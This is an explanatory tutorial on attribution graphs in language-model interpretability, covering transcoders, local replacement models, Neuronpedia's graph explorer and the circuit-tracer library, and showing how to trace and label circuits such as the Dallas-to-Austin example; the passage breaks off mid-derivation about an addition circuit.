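# Learning to reason about language-model circuits with interactive attribution graphs

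## What is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph maps the steps a language model takes to produce its next piece of text for one particular prompt. The pieces of the prompt are at one end, and the model's leading candidates for the next piece are at the other. Between them are intermediate items, many with labels a person can understand, such as "Texas" or "say a sport". Arrows connect the items, and each arrow has a number showing how much one item directly raises or lowers another.

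Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). Most of the paper's examples come from a small 18-layer research model. One prompt was the name of an invented organisation, The National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the main routes to this output start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs from the word to items that promote its first letter, then to an item for saying "DAG".

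Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its output. In this field, a circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish work that looks for the components behind an ability, such as comparing two numbers, across a whole dataset from work that explains a single query. An attribution graph explains a single query, so a graph for one prompt about Dallas doesn't show how the model handles geography in general.

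### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks). The research model in the acronym example also has a special token for capital letters, so it produces the token "dag" rather than "DAG". A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding.

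Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. The whole method depends on this, because a researcher can split the sum into its terms and ask how much each one contributed. Before a layer uses the vector, the model normalises it, mainly by dividing it by a measure of its overall size.

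Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every position a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones. These weights add up to 1 and form the head's attention pattern. The head then brings over a transformed version of the vectors at those positions, in proportion to the weights. The QK (query-key) circuit is the part of the head that computes the weights, and the OV (output-value) circuit is the part that transforms the vectors. With the weights held constant, the OV circuit is plain matrix multiplication.

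A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the activations of the layer's neurons. MLP layers handle much of a model's factual recall, but the nonlinear function makes it hard to trace how their inputs affect their outputs.

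After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%.

### Neurons and features

Neurons are hard to use as the units of an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons. In *circuit-tracer*, which introduces an open-source library for computing attribution graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add that, in practice, it is hard to tell when a neuron is really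 active because neurons often have non-zero values.

A feature is a learned unit, used in place of a neuron, that is active on few tokens and often corresponds to something a person can describe. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) found a feature in the small model GPT-2 whose strongest direct inputs from the vocabulary were the fragments "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". It seems to respond to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

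Readable features appear to be common, though the evidence is modest. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder (the kind of network that attribution graphs rely on) and 50 from a sparse autoencoder (an older, related kind), and judged each one without knowing which network it came from. They saw a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features, were unsure about 8 and found none in 1. For the autoencoder, the counts were 38, 8 and 4. The features came from a single layer of a single model, and the judges were the method's inventors.

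They are not universal, though. In the basketball graph, one of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The contrast with neurons may also be less sharp than it looked in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues also tried neurons, ignoring those below an activation threshold. Transcoder features did substantially better on their measures, although the researchers expected neuron graphs to yield useful insights too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built replacements for MLP layers from the most active neurons plus learned corrections, and describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise" in its subtitle. It is safest to take "feature" to mean a unit that some training run produced, without assuming that the language model uses the matching concept.

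### Transcoders

Features do not sit inside the language model as ready-made parts. Researchers get them by training a second, sparse network, the transcoder, to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, a transcoder with input x computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly the feature responds to an input. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is scaled by the activation and added to the output. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output, plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero.

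Feature dictionaries are large, but only a small fraction of their features are active on any given token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used 163,840 features per layer for Qwen-3, a family of open models. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model had 10 million features in total, with an average of 88 active per token.

The older sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a model. It gives a readable description of what the model represents there, but not of how an MLP layer computes its output from its input. To connect an autoencoder feature before the layer with one after it, a researcher has to trace through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes from input to input. A transcoder replaces the whole layer, so the connection no longer passes through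 those neurons.

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this and used it to trace chains of features backwards from a feature of interest. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially the same. They added nodes for the transcoder's errors, a pruning procedure based on the whole graph, and a much richer interface, and they used a different kind of transcoder.

The difference lies in where features can write. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the kind that Dunefsky and colleagues used, features write only to the output of their own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features read at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over that layer and every layer before it:

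ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), for all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′. Researchers train all the layers of a CLT jointly, whereas they can train each PLT by itself.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' PLT graph contained a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, that path shrank to features at layer 1, because one feature can contribute directly to all later layers. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but if the original model does build up "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the CLT graph does not show this.

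CLTs also take a lot of compute. A model with 20 layers needs 20 decoder matrices for PLTs but 210 for a CLT, because each layer's features need a separate decoder for every layer they can reach. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, would take roughly 3,844 hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics chip). Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs for their study of Qwen-3. The graphs are otherwise built the same way with both kinds.

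### From the original model to the local replacement model

The first step is to replace the original model's MLP layers with transcoders. The resulting replacement model keeps attention and normalisation as usual and accepts any prompt, but it only roughly reproduces the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a diverse set of test prompts. To exclude the easiest cases, the set included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The mismatch is partly due to errors compounding across layers. A small error at one layer changes the input to the next, so later transcoders receive activations unlike those in their training data.

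Since the aim is to explain the original model, the second step removes the discrepancy for one prompt at a time. A program runs the original model on the prompt, records what happens inside, and builds the local replacement model. This is the replacement model with three changes:

- It freezes the attention patterns. Every head uses the weights that it had in the original run.
- It freezes the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream.
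- It adds an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.

Everything else still operates, including the OV part of attention. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the construction to an image generator, specifies that normalisation still subtracts the mean, because this is a linear operation, and that only the denominator stays fixed.

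Freezing the attention weights and normalization denominators makes the connections between features linear. In an ordinary run, doubling a feature's contribution to the residual stream would not simply double its later effects, because the attention weights and denominators would also change. Once they are constants, only additions and matrix multiplications connect one feature to the next, and the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own activation function. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph does not show why the attention patterns were what they were.

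The error terms make every activation and logit of the local replacement model equal those of the original model on this prompt, up to rounding. Because the construction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder whose features never activate and whose output is always zero would still produce a perfect match, because the error term would equal the entire MLP output, but the graph would contain no features. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

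### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is the graph of direct linear effects in the local replacement model. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output, at one position, that the transcoder failed to reproduce | No | Yes |
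| Output | The logit of one candidate next token | Yes | No |

A feature has one node for each position where it is active, and none if it is inactive. The circuit-tracer library adds output nodes for the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. An error node affects other nodes but has no inputs or meaning of its own, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one.

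An edge runs from a source s to a target t, and its weight is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is a linear weight, the change in the target per unit of source activation. If the target is a feature, this is the change in its preactivation, the value before the activation function. Tokens and error nodes have no activation, so their whole vector replaces the scaled decoder vector.

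To find w(s→t), a program works out how much of what the source adds to the residual stream reaches the target, and in what form. For PLTs, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a calculation with three factors: the source's decoder vector, a Jacobian, and the target's encoder vector. The Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each number in the residual stream at the target's place would change if any one number at the source's place rose slightly. With a CLT, the source has a decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the program sums over those layers that come before the target.

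The program computes the slopes with stopped gradients, which means it treats the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the outputs of the MLP layers as constants, even though they would respond to the change in a normal run. The source can then affect the target only straight along the residual stream or across positions through the OV part of one or more attention heads. The Jacobian adds up all such routes. Holding the MLP outputs constant makes the effect direct. If the source also influences the target through a third feature, that influence appears as a path of two edges and not in the edge between source and target.

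The program calculates edges backwards, from target to source. For each target, it runs a single backward pass (an operation also used to train neural networks) to find every edge into that target. Hanna and Ameisen limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features and report times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version.

Although w(s→t) is called a weight, it can change from prompt to prompt, because when attention heads carry part of the effect, it includes the attention weights from that run. It is nearly fixed for two features at the same position with no attention head in between. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that in this case, apart from normalisation, the contribution is the source's activation times the dot product of the two feature vectors, and the dot product is the same on every prompt.

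### A worked preactivation

Because everything between features is linear, a feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, adding up the edges into a hypothetical "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" gives that feature's preactivation.

| Source | Activation | Linear weight | Edge weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token "Dallas" | – | – | +2.0 |
| Earlier feature, "American cities" | 3.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
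| Earlier feature, "given names" | 2.0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | +1.0 |
| Preactivation of "Texas" | | | 4.0 |

The linear weight of 0.5 for "American cities" might be the sum of two paths. Suppose 0.4 comes directly through the residual stream. The other 0.1 comes through an attention head that gives this position an attention weight of 0.2. The head's OV matrix maps the decoder vector to a vector whose dot product with the "Texas" encoder vector is 0.5, so the head contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

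The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues then apply the JumpReLU activation function to the sum, which returns a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. With a threshold of 1.0, the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4.0, which is the a_s in the weight of every edge that leaves it. If its linear weight to the logit for "Austin" is 0.25, that edge has a weight of 4.0 × 0.25 = +1.0. If the sum had been 0.8, the feature would have been inactive and the graph would have no "Texas" node at that position.

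(Readers who check this against *Circuit Tracing* will find the sum printed there with w where the definitions call for A. Transcoders with bias terms also add a constant to each preactivation, which the example leaves out.)

The contributions from the token, the two features and the error node add up to the full preactivation, but they don't fully explain it. One of the four units comes from the error node, and the graph doesn't show what produced it. The source might be a concept the transcoder never learned, or many small inaccuracies that happen to point the same way.

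### Original model, replacement model and graph

An attribution graph is neither the original model nor the replacement model, but the three are easy to confuse in conversation. A Texas feature, for example, belongs to a transcoder, but "the model has a Texas feature" sounds like a statement about the original model, which has neurons, attention heads and a residual stream. The statement usually means that some direction in the original model's activations plays the role that the feature's label describes, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments on the original model.

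The replacement model is a complete language model that can run on any prompt and may get the answer wrong. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder's output approximates the true MLP output, from replacement, which is how closely the whole substituted model behaves like the original. The paper measures replacement by comparing the two models' probabilities and top candidates. Despite its name, the replacement score that accompanies most attribution graphs counts as a measure of reconstruction in the paper. A good replacement score does not establish that the replacement model would have produced the right token by itself.

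The graph describes the local replacement model on one prompt only. If a user changes "Dallas" to "Oakland", the tools must compute a new graph, with new attention patterns, new error terms and a different set of active features. Even on the original prompt, the graph's predictions assume that the attention patterns, denominators and error terms stay fixed, though in the original model they can change when a feature is removed. Under that assumption, removing the "American cities" feature from the example would lower the preactivation of "Texas" by exactly 1.5 through the edge between them.

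## What was released in 2025, and what does the explorer offer now?

Readers could view the graphs in Anthropic's March 2025 paper, but there was no public code for making new ones. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released such code and a web interface (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

The code is the circuit-tracer library. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it through the Anthropic Fellows programme. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, the first two names on the March paper, mentored them. The web interface is part of Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring the insides of AI models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, and his organisation, Decode Research, built the graph explorer. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its supporters, so the explorer isn't fully independent of the company that invented the method.

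Anthropic gave three uses for the tools:

- tracing circuits, by generating attribution graphs for supported models
- viewing, annotating and sharing the graphs
- testing hypotheses, by changing feature values and observing how the output changes (steering).

The developers had already studied multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They also published graphs they had not yet analysed so that others could search them for circuits.

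Earlier open-source tools covered parts of this work but were harder to use. Hanna and colleagues point out that researchers previously had to build a dataset of prompts and choose a metric before looking for a feature circuit, whereas circuit-tracer needs only one prompt. Circuit-tracer also handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with a maximum of 2 billion in earlier open-source work.

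Other groups built their own versions at about the same time. The open research group EleutherAI released a library called Attribute, and the interpretability company Goodfire built an internal implementation. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these efforts reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. They add that the behaviours found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger model Anthropic had studied.

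### Browser, notebook and command line

| Route | Skills | Hardware | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuronpedia, in a browser | No coding | A computer with a reasonably large screen | Those with graph support on the site |
| Google Colab notebook | A little Python | A free cloud GPU (graphics chip) | Gemma-2-2B |
| Command line or Python on one's own machine | Installing software and using a terminal | A GPU with at least 15 GB of memory, up to 40 GB for larger models | Any compatible model with transcoders |

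In the browser, a user clicks "New Graph", types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later. Neuronpedia also supplies a short description of each feature, written by a language model. The local version of circuit-tracer doesn't include these descriptions, so its users have to read example texts to work out what each feature responds to.

The notebook suits someone who wants to see the code without buying a GPU. One library call loads a model, and another computes a graph. Hanna and colleagues offer only Gemma-2-2B on Colab because its free machines have 12.7 GB of RAM and 15 GB of GPU memory. With that model, users can generate graphs, view them and steer features.

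A single terminal command takes a prompt and the name of a transcoder set, computes the graph, prunes it and opens it in a local web page. Most of the difficulty is in the set-up. When Hanna and colleagues described the library in November 2025, the whole model had to fit on one GPU, and alternatives such as Apple's MPS were not supported. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they are used to explain, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them as needed. Local users can also investigate more specific questions, such as why one candidate token scored higher than another, by computing a graph for the difference between the two tokens' logits.

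(Readers who install the library from PyPI, Python's public package index, should check where the code comes from. An account called Caerii published version 0.5.0 from its own repository, although the readme's citation points to Decode Research's.)

More models are available for local use than in the browser. The readme for that version of Hanna and colleagues' library, circuit-tracer, lists transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that circuit-tracer could now work with any model in the widely used Transformers library if the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. It does this through a second backend, which the readme describes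 as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient than the default.

"Any model" here means any model for which someone has trained a transcoder for every MLP layer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing the activations from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes. Most researchers avoid this by keeping a small buffer of activations and refilling it. Even so, few learners will train their own transcoders, so in practice they can study only the models for which someone else has done it.

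### How the explorer has grown

At first the explorer generated graphs only for Gemma-2-2B. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that by 13 June 2025 users could enter their own prompts, adjust the pruning, save selected parts of a graph, share them by link, and upload graphs from other tools. Programmers could also request a graph from Neuronpedia with one line of Python.

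Steering became available in the browser in August 2025. Until then, users could propose a circuit in the browser but had to move to the notebook or a local installation to test it. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) also announced graphs for Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Prompts for these graphs could have at most 64 tokens, and steering did not yet work for this model.

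A limit of 64 tokens is plenty for a short factual question. The explorer's standard example, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", takes 11, including a marker for the start of the text. The limit is tight for a reasoning model, though, because the prompt has to include any earlier reasoning that the user wants the graph to cover. Longer prompts take more computation because doubling the length roughly doubles the number of active features and so quadruples the number of possible edges. Long graphs are also hard to read on a screen, so Lin added a switch for prompts over 16 tokens that spreads the graph out and lets users scroll sideways.

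In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a new set of sparse networks for the whole Gemma 3 family, which its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents as a resource for safety research. Neuronpedia next added graphs for Gemma 3, in January 2026. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna's *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) announced a new kind of graph for Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. These graphs add nodes for attention, which the explorer draws as triangles to distinguish them from the circles for transcoder features. Selecting a triangle also shows the features that contributed most to where the model attended.

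| Model | Graphs since | Source of the features | Published restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | May 2025 | Gemma Scope | None specific to the model |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | Hanna and Piotrowski | At launch, 64 tokens and no steering |
| Gemma 3 | January 2026 | Gemma Scope 2 | None specific to the model |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with attention nodes | April 2026 | OpenMOSS | None specific to the model |

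The 64-token limit may no longer apply. On 31 August 2026, Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, announced new software that runs circuit tracing and Neuronpedia's other tools. He wrote that its speed allows the site to host larger models and accept more tokens in each application, but he did not give a token limit for graphs. It is also unclear whether steering is available for the newer models, because the version 0.5.0 readme mentions steering on Neuronpedia only for Gemma-2-2B.

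The explorer cannot draw graphs for every model on Neuronpedia. In autumn 2026 the home page listed more than 40 models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For many of them the site offers sparse autoencoders or other tools that are useful for browsing features but not enough for circuit tracing. The site's menu listed April 2026 as the date of the last major change to Circuit Tracer. Most later posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, have headlines about other interpretability tools.

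The latest public usage figures are from 2025, and the 2026 posts about circuit tracing give no newer total. Lin reported almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, about two weeks after the release, and Lindsey and colleagues reported over 7,000 in August. That is more than 300 graphs a day at first and roughly 40 a day over the following weeks, although the exact date of the second count is uncertain. These are counts of graphs, not users, so they don't show how many users were students or how many spent time studying a graph.

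### Which transcoders produce the graphs

The default graphs for Gemma-2-2B use per-layer transcoders (PLTs), whereas the main graphs in Anthropic's paper use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Google DeepMind trained the PLTs for Gemma Scope, its 2024 collection of sparse networks for Gemma 2. On the Circuit Tracer page that Neuronpedia hosts for Hanna and colleagues, the preselected set has about 16,000 features per layer, or roughly 426,000 across the model's 26 layers. This is far fewer than the 10 million in Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT.

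Some differences between the explorer and the paper therefore don't come from the language models. Paths in PLT graphs tend to be longer, as in the Copenhagen example, so the number of steps in a path doesn't measure how many reasoning steps the model takes.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder and found that CLTs generally did better. They trained transcoders of roughly matched size on GPT-2 and scored graphs for 260 prompts by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to prompt tokens rather than error nodes. PLTs were "not dramatically worse". CLTs also did better on a small Llama model. This makes the default graphs a reasonable place to start, though neither test used Gemma.

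The first release of circuit-tracer supported only PLTs. Version 0.2.0 added CLTs in August 2025, along with trained CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* provides a larger Gemma-2-2B set, with about 98,000 features per layer, which users can browse on Neuronpedia. For Qwen3-4B, the explorer uses PLTs by the same two researchers, with about 164,000 features per layer, according to the graph page for Hanna and colleagues' tool.

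Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lists both transcoders and CLTs in Google DeepMind's release for Gemma 3. For attribution graphs, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends transcoders with an affine skip connection, a linear route from the layer's input to its output that bypasses the features, and calls these connections "strictly beneficial". Lindsey and colleagues had found that skip connections reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but didn't improve the replacement score, while on Llama they gave some advantage overall. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model and the measure.

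The Gemma 3 transcoders also come in different widths. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that wider ones, with 262,000 features per layer, support richer analysis, but suggests that users may prefer those with 16,000 because generating graphs can require a great deal of computation.

### Sharing, uploading and the Claude graphs

When a user pins nodes and groups them into supernodes, the interface saves those choices in the web address, along with the graph's name. One link that Hanna and colleagues provide for the Dallas graph contains five labelled groups, including "Texas" with six features, "capital" with five, and "state" with two. The labels are one person's judgement about what the features do. Anyone who opens the link sees the same groups, so a teacher can easily hand out an annotated example, or a student can submit one.

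Uploading a graph takes more work. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires a structured text file that lists every node, every edge, and each edge's weight, and it provides a tool that checks the file for errors. The model must have an entry on Neuronpedia, but users can create one. Early uploads included a GPT-2 graph from Goodfire and a graph of a four-layer model from EleutherAI.

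The common format also lets people build other tools for the same graphs. Michael Kenney wrote one that loads a Neuronpedia graph and uses a technique from systems biology to look for small recurring patterns of connections.

Uploaded graphs require some caution because the file format makes much of the background information optional. An uploader doesn't have to say which transcoders produced the graph, what software computed it or how heavily they pruned it. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a missing node was absent from the full graph or whether the uploader's settings removed it.

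The explorer's public menu also includes Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone can open them, but Anthropic has not released the model's weights or transcoders. Nobody outside the company can therefore regenerate the graphs, compute a new one for a changed prompt, or steer a feature to check what it does.

Outsiders can look for the same mechanism only in an open model. For the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B activated "Texas" features and then features for saying "Austin", as Anthropic had reported for Haiku. They also found shortcut paths that went straight from Dallas to Austin. This is evidence that a second model takes the intermediate step, but it can't confirm the details of the Haiku graph.

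## How does a reader get from a graph to a proposed circuit?

The explorer's standard example, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", suits a first session because the answer depends on two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so a reader can look for it between the input and the output. The prompt also stops just before the answer, as the workshop slides *Looking Inside Neural Networks* recommend for prompts in general, because the aim is to see how the model comes up with the missing word.

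The explorer's ready-made graph for this prompt already has someone else's groups and labels, so a reader who wants practice should generate a new graph for Gemma-2-2B.

### Following the graph back from "Austin"

The explorer draws the prompt's tokens at the bottom of the graph and the candidate next tokens at the top. The reader first chooses which candidate to explain. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports a 30% probability for "Austin" on almost the same prompt, without "Fact:". Other tokens shared the remaining 70%, and a path that ends at one of them explains a different answer.

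Clicking on "Austin" shows the nodes with direct edges into it. The reader opens the strongest few, reads their descriptions, and does the same with the inputs to each node that looks relevant. In the graph that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues made for a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", these steps lead from "say Austin" features to "Texas" features and then to the token "Dallas". In practice, a reader stops at a token, at an error node, or when the remaining inputs are small.

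Readers can pin a node by clicking it while holding Ctrl (or Cmd on a Mac). This adds the node to a smaller graph that they build alongside the full one. For example, the link in the workshop slides pins the node with identifier 20_15589_10, which is feature 15589 at layer 20 and position 10. Positions start from zero, so position 10 is the word "is".

The last step is to write the hypothesis down. Neuronpedia gives it as a chain from Dallas to Texas to capital to Austin. This is easy to remember, but the middle arrow can mislead. Attention only brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and in this prompt "capital" comes before "Dallas". A feature on the word "capital" therefore can't receive anything from a "Texas" feature on the word "Dallas". The two have to meet later, at "is". It is clearer to write separate routes:

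- Texas route: "Dallas" → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"
- capital route: "capital" → say a capital city → say Austin → "Austin"
- shortcut: "Dallas" → say Austin → "Austin"

The hypothesis should include the shortcut, a direct association between the two cities, because Lindsey and colleagues found it alongside the two-step inference through Texas. The model seems to combine both routes.

Comparing single edges is a poor way to judge which route is stronger. Suppose, with made-up numbers and ignoring signs, that "Texas" features supply 30% of the input to a "say Austin" feature and "Dallas" supplies 10% directly. In the worked example of a preactivation, "Dallas" supplied 2.0 of the 5.0 units of input to "Texas", or 40%. The route from "Dallas" through "Texas" therefore carries 40% of 30%, or 12%, compared with 10% for the direct route. The two routes are nearly equal, even though the edge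 from "Texas" is three times as large as the direct edge from "Dallas".

Whether a path counts as a shortcut also depends on how its features are labelled. If a feature labelled "Dallas" is also active for Houston and San Antonio, it may already carry the information that the city is in Texas. The path that seems to skip the Texas step would then include it.

### What a feature's name rests on

A person or a language model gives each feature a name, such as "Texas", based on the texts on which the feature is active, the tokens it promotes, and its neighbours in the graph.

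The example texts come from large public datasets, with highlights on the tokens where the feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues show the strongest examples and a range of weaker ones. The weaker ones are useful because a feature with one clear meaning at high activations often responds to unrelated things at low ones. The promoted tokens are those whose logits the feature raises most through its direct connection to the output. They are most useful for interpreting features in late layers, since much of an early feature's effect passes through other features. Neighbouring features help when the other evidence is vague. A feature that receives input from "Dallas" and feeds "say Austin" might be labelled "Texas", but the reasoning becomes circular if the reader then cites the feature as evidence of a Texas step.

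Input features, which are common in early layers, are among the easiest to name. They respond to one token or a few closely related ones, so a reader can usually name them from the example texts alone. Birardi and Paulo show a feature at layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on "iPhone" wherever the word appears and on almost nothing else.

More abstract features, common in middle layers, are harder to name. One at layer 4 is active on "Edward", "Hopper" and the title of Hopper's painting *Nighthawks*. No single word covers these, so the reader has to choose a concept, such as Hopper or American painters. More examples can help the reader choose.

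Output features, common in late layers, promote a particular next token or group of tokens. By convention their names start with "say", as in "say Austin". They are easy to misread because the relevant token is the one after the token where the feature is active. For example, feature 74108 at layer 20 is active only on "is" in the Dallas prompt, with a value of 3.6, so it looks like a detector for that word. Birardi and Paulo tested it on five other sentences and found that it peaks on various small words directly before "capital", with a maximum of about 63. They named it "Say (capital)". This name is still ambiguous, because it could mean that the feature promotes the word "capital" or the names of capital cities.

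A reader can use the same approach by hand. If the names "Texas" and "American places" both seem to fit, testing a few sentences about Houston, Oklahoma City and Chicago will often distinguish them. This takes much less work than reading another fifty examples that both names fit.

### Automatic names

Nobody has time to do this for every feature, so the explorer's automatic names are a useful starting point. Neuronpedia's older naming method mainly gave a language model the texts and tokens where the feature was most active. In June 2025, Lin introduced a method that adds two lists, the tokens the feature promotes most and the tokens that directly follow its strongest activations. The language model looks for a pattern in these lists and describes it in as few words as possible. If the pattern is in the tokens that follow the activations, the name is "say" plus the pattern.

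Lin's main example is feature 5943 at layer 21, from the same set of transcoders that the standard Dallas graph uses. The old method labeled it as a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method labeled it "cities", because the tokens the feature promoted most were all cities. For another feature, at layer 20, the promoted tokens didn't help identify it, but the token after each strong activation was always "8". The new method therefore labeled it "say 8" instead of the old method's "citation numbers".

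Lin also noted that the method may miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it is designed to give short answers and often works from lists of tokens without their full context. He had not yet found a case where this happened. But he gave only a few examples and no accuracy rate, so a reader can't tell how often the names are wrong.

The name "cities" is also less clear than "say a city" would be, because it describes an output, the tokens that the feature promotes, but looks like the name of an input feature. A reader who sees "cities" above the word "is" could conclude that the model has recognised a city there, when the evidence is that the feature makes a city's name more likely to come next.

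Lin also ran the new method on only the last ten of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, layers 16 to 25. Features in earlier layers, including many of the input features at the start of the Texas route, still had names from older methods. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from their own system's automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

### A wrong name in an addition circuit

Human labels can be wrong too, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does sums such as 36 + 59. Addition is unusual because a researcher can check a feature's label completely. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a plot of the feature's activation on all of them shows exactly which ones activate it.

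Before making such plots, they had named features from example texts and had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". The plot showed that this feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Those sums end in 5, so the tokens that followed the feature in the example texts all fitted the wrong name. But the feature is not active for other sums that end in 5, such as 7 + 8 and 1 + 4. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, and only 200 add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 (counting both orders).

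This mistake changes the proposed circuit because the misnamed feature is an entry in a lookup table, an intermediate step between recognising the two digits and representing the answer. With the wrong name, the proposed circuit omits that step, and the model seems to go straight from the digits to the sum.

A feature can't make that jump in one step. If a feature receives separate inputs from the two numbers, its preactivation has the form

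p(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) + c

where g(x) is the contribution of the first number, h(y) that of the second, and c a constant. It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

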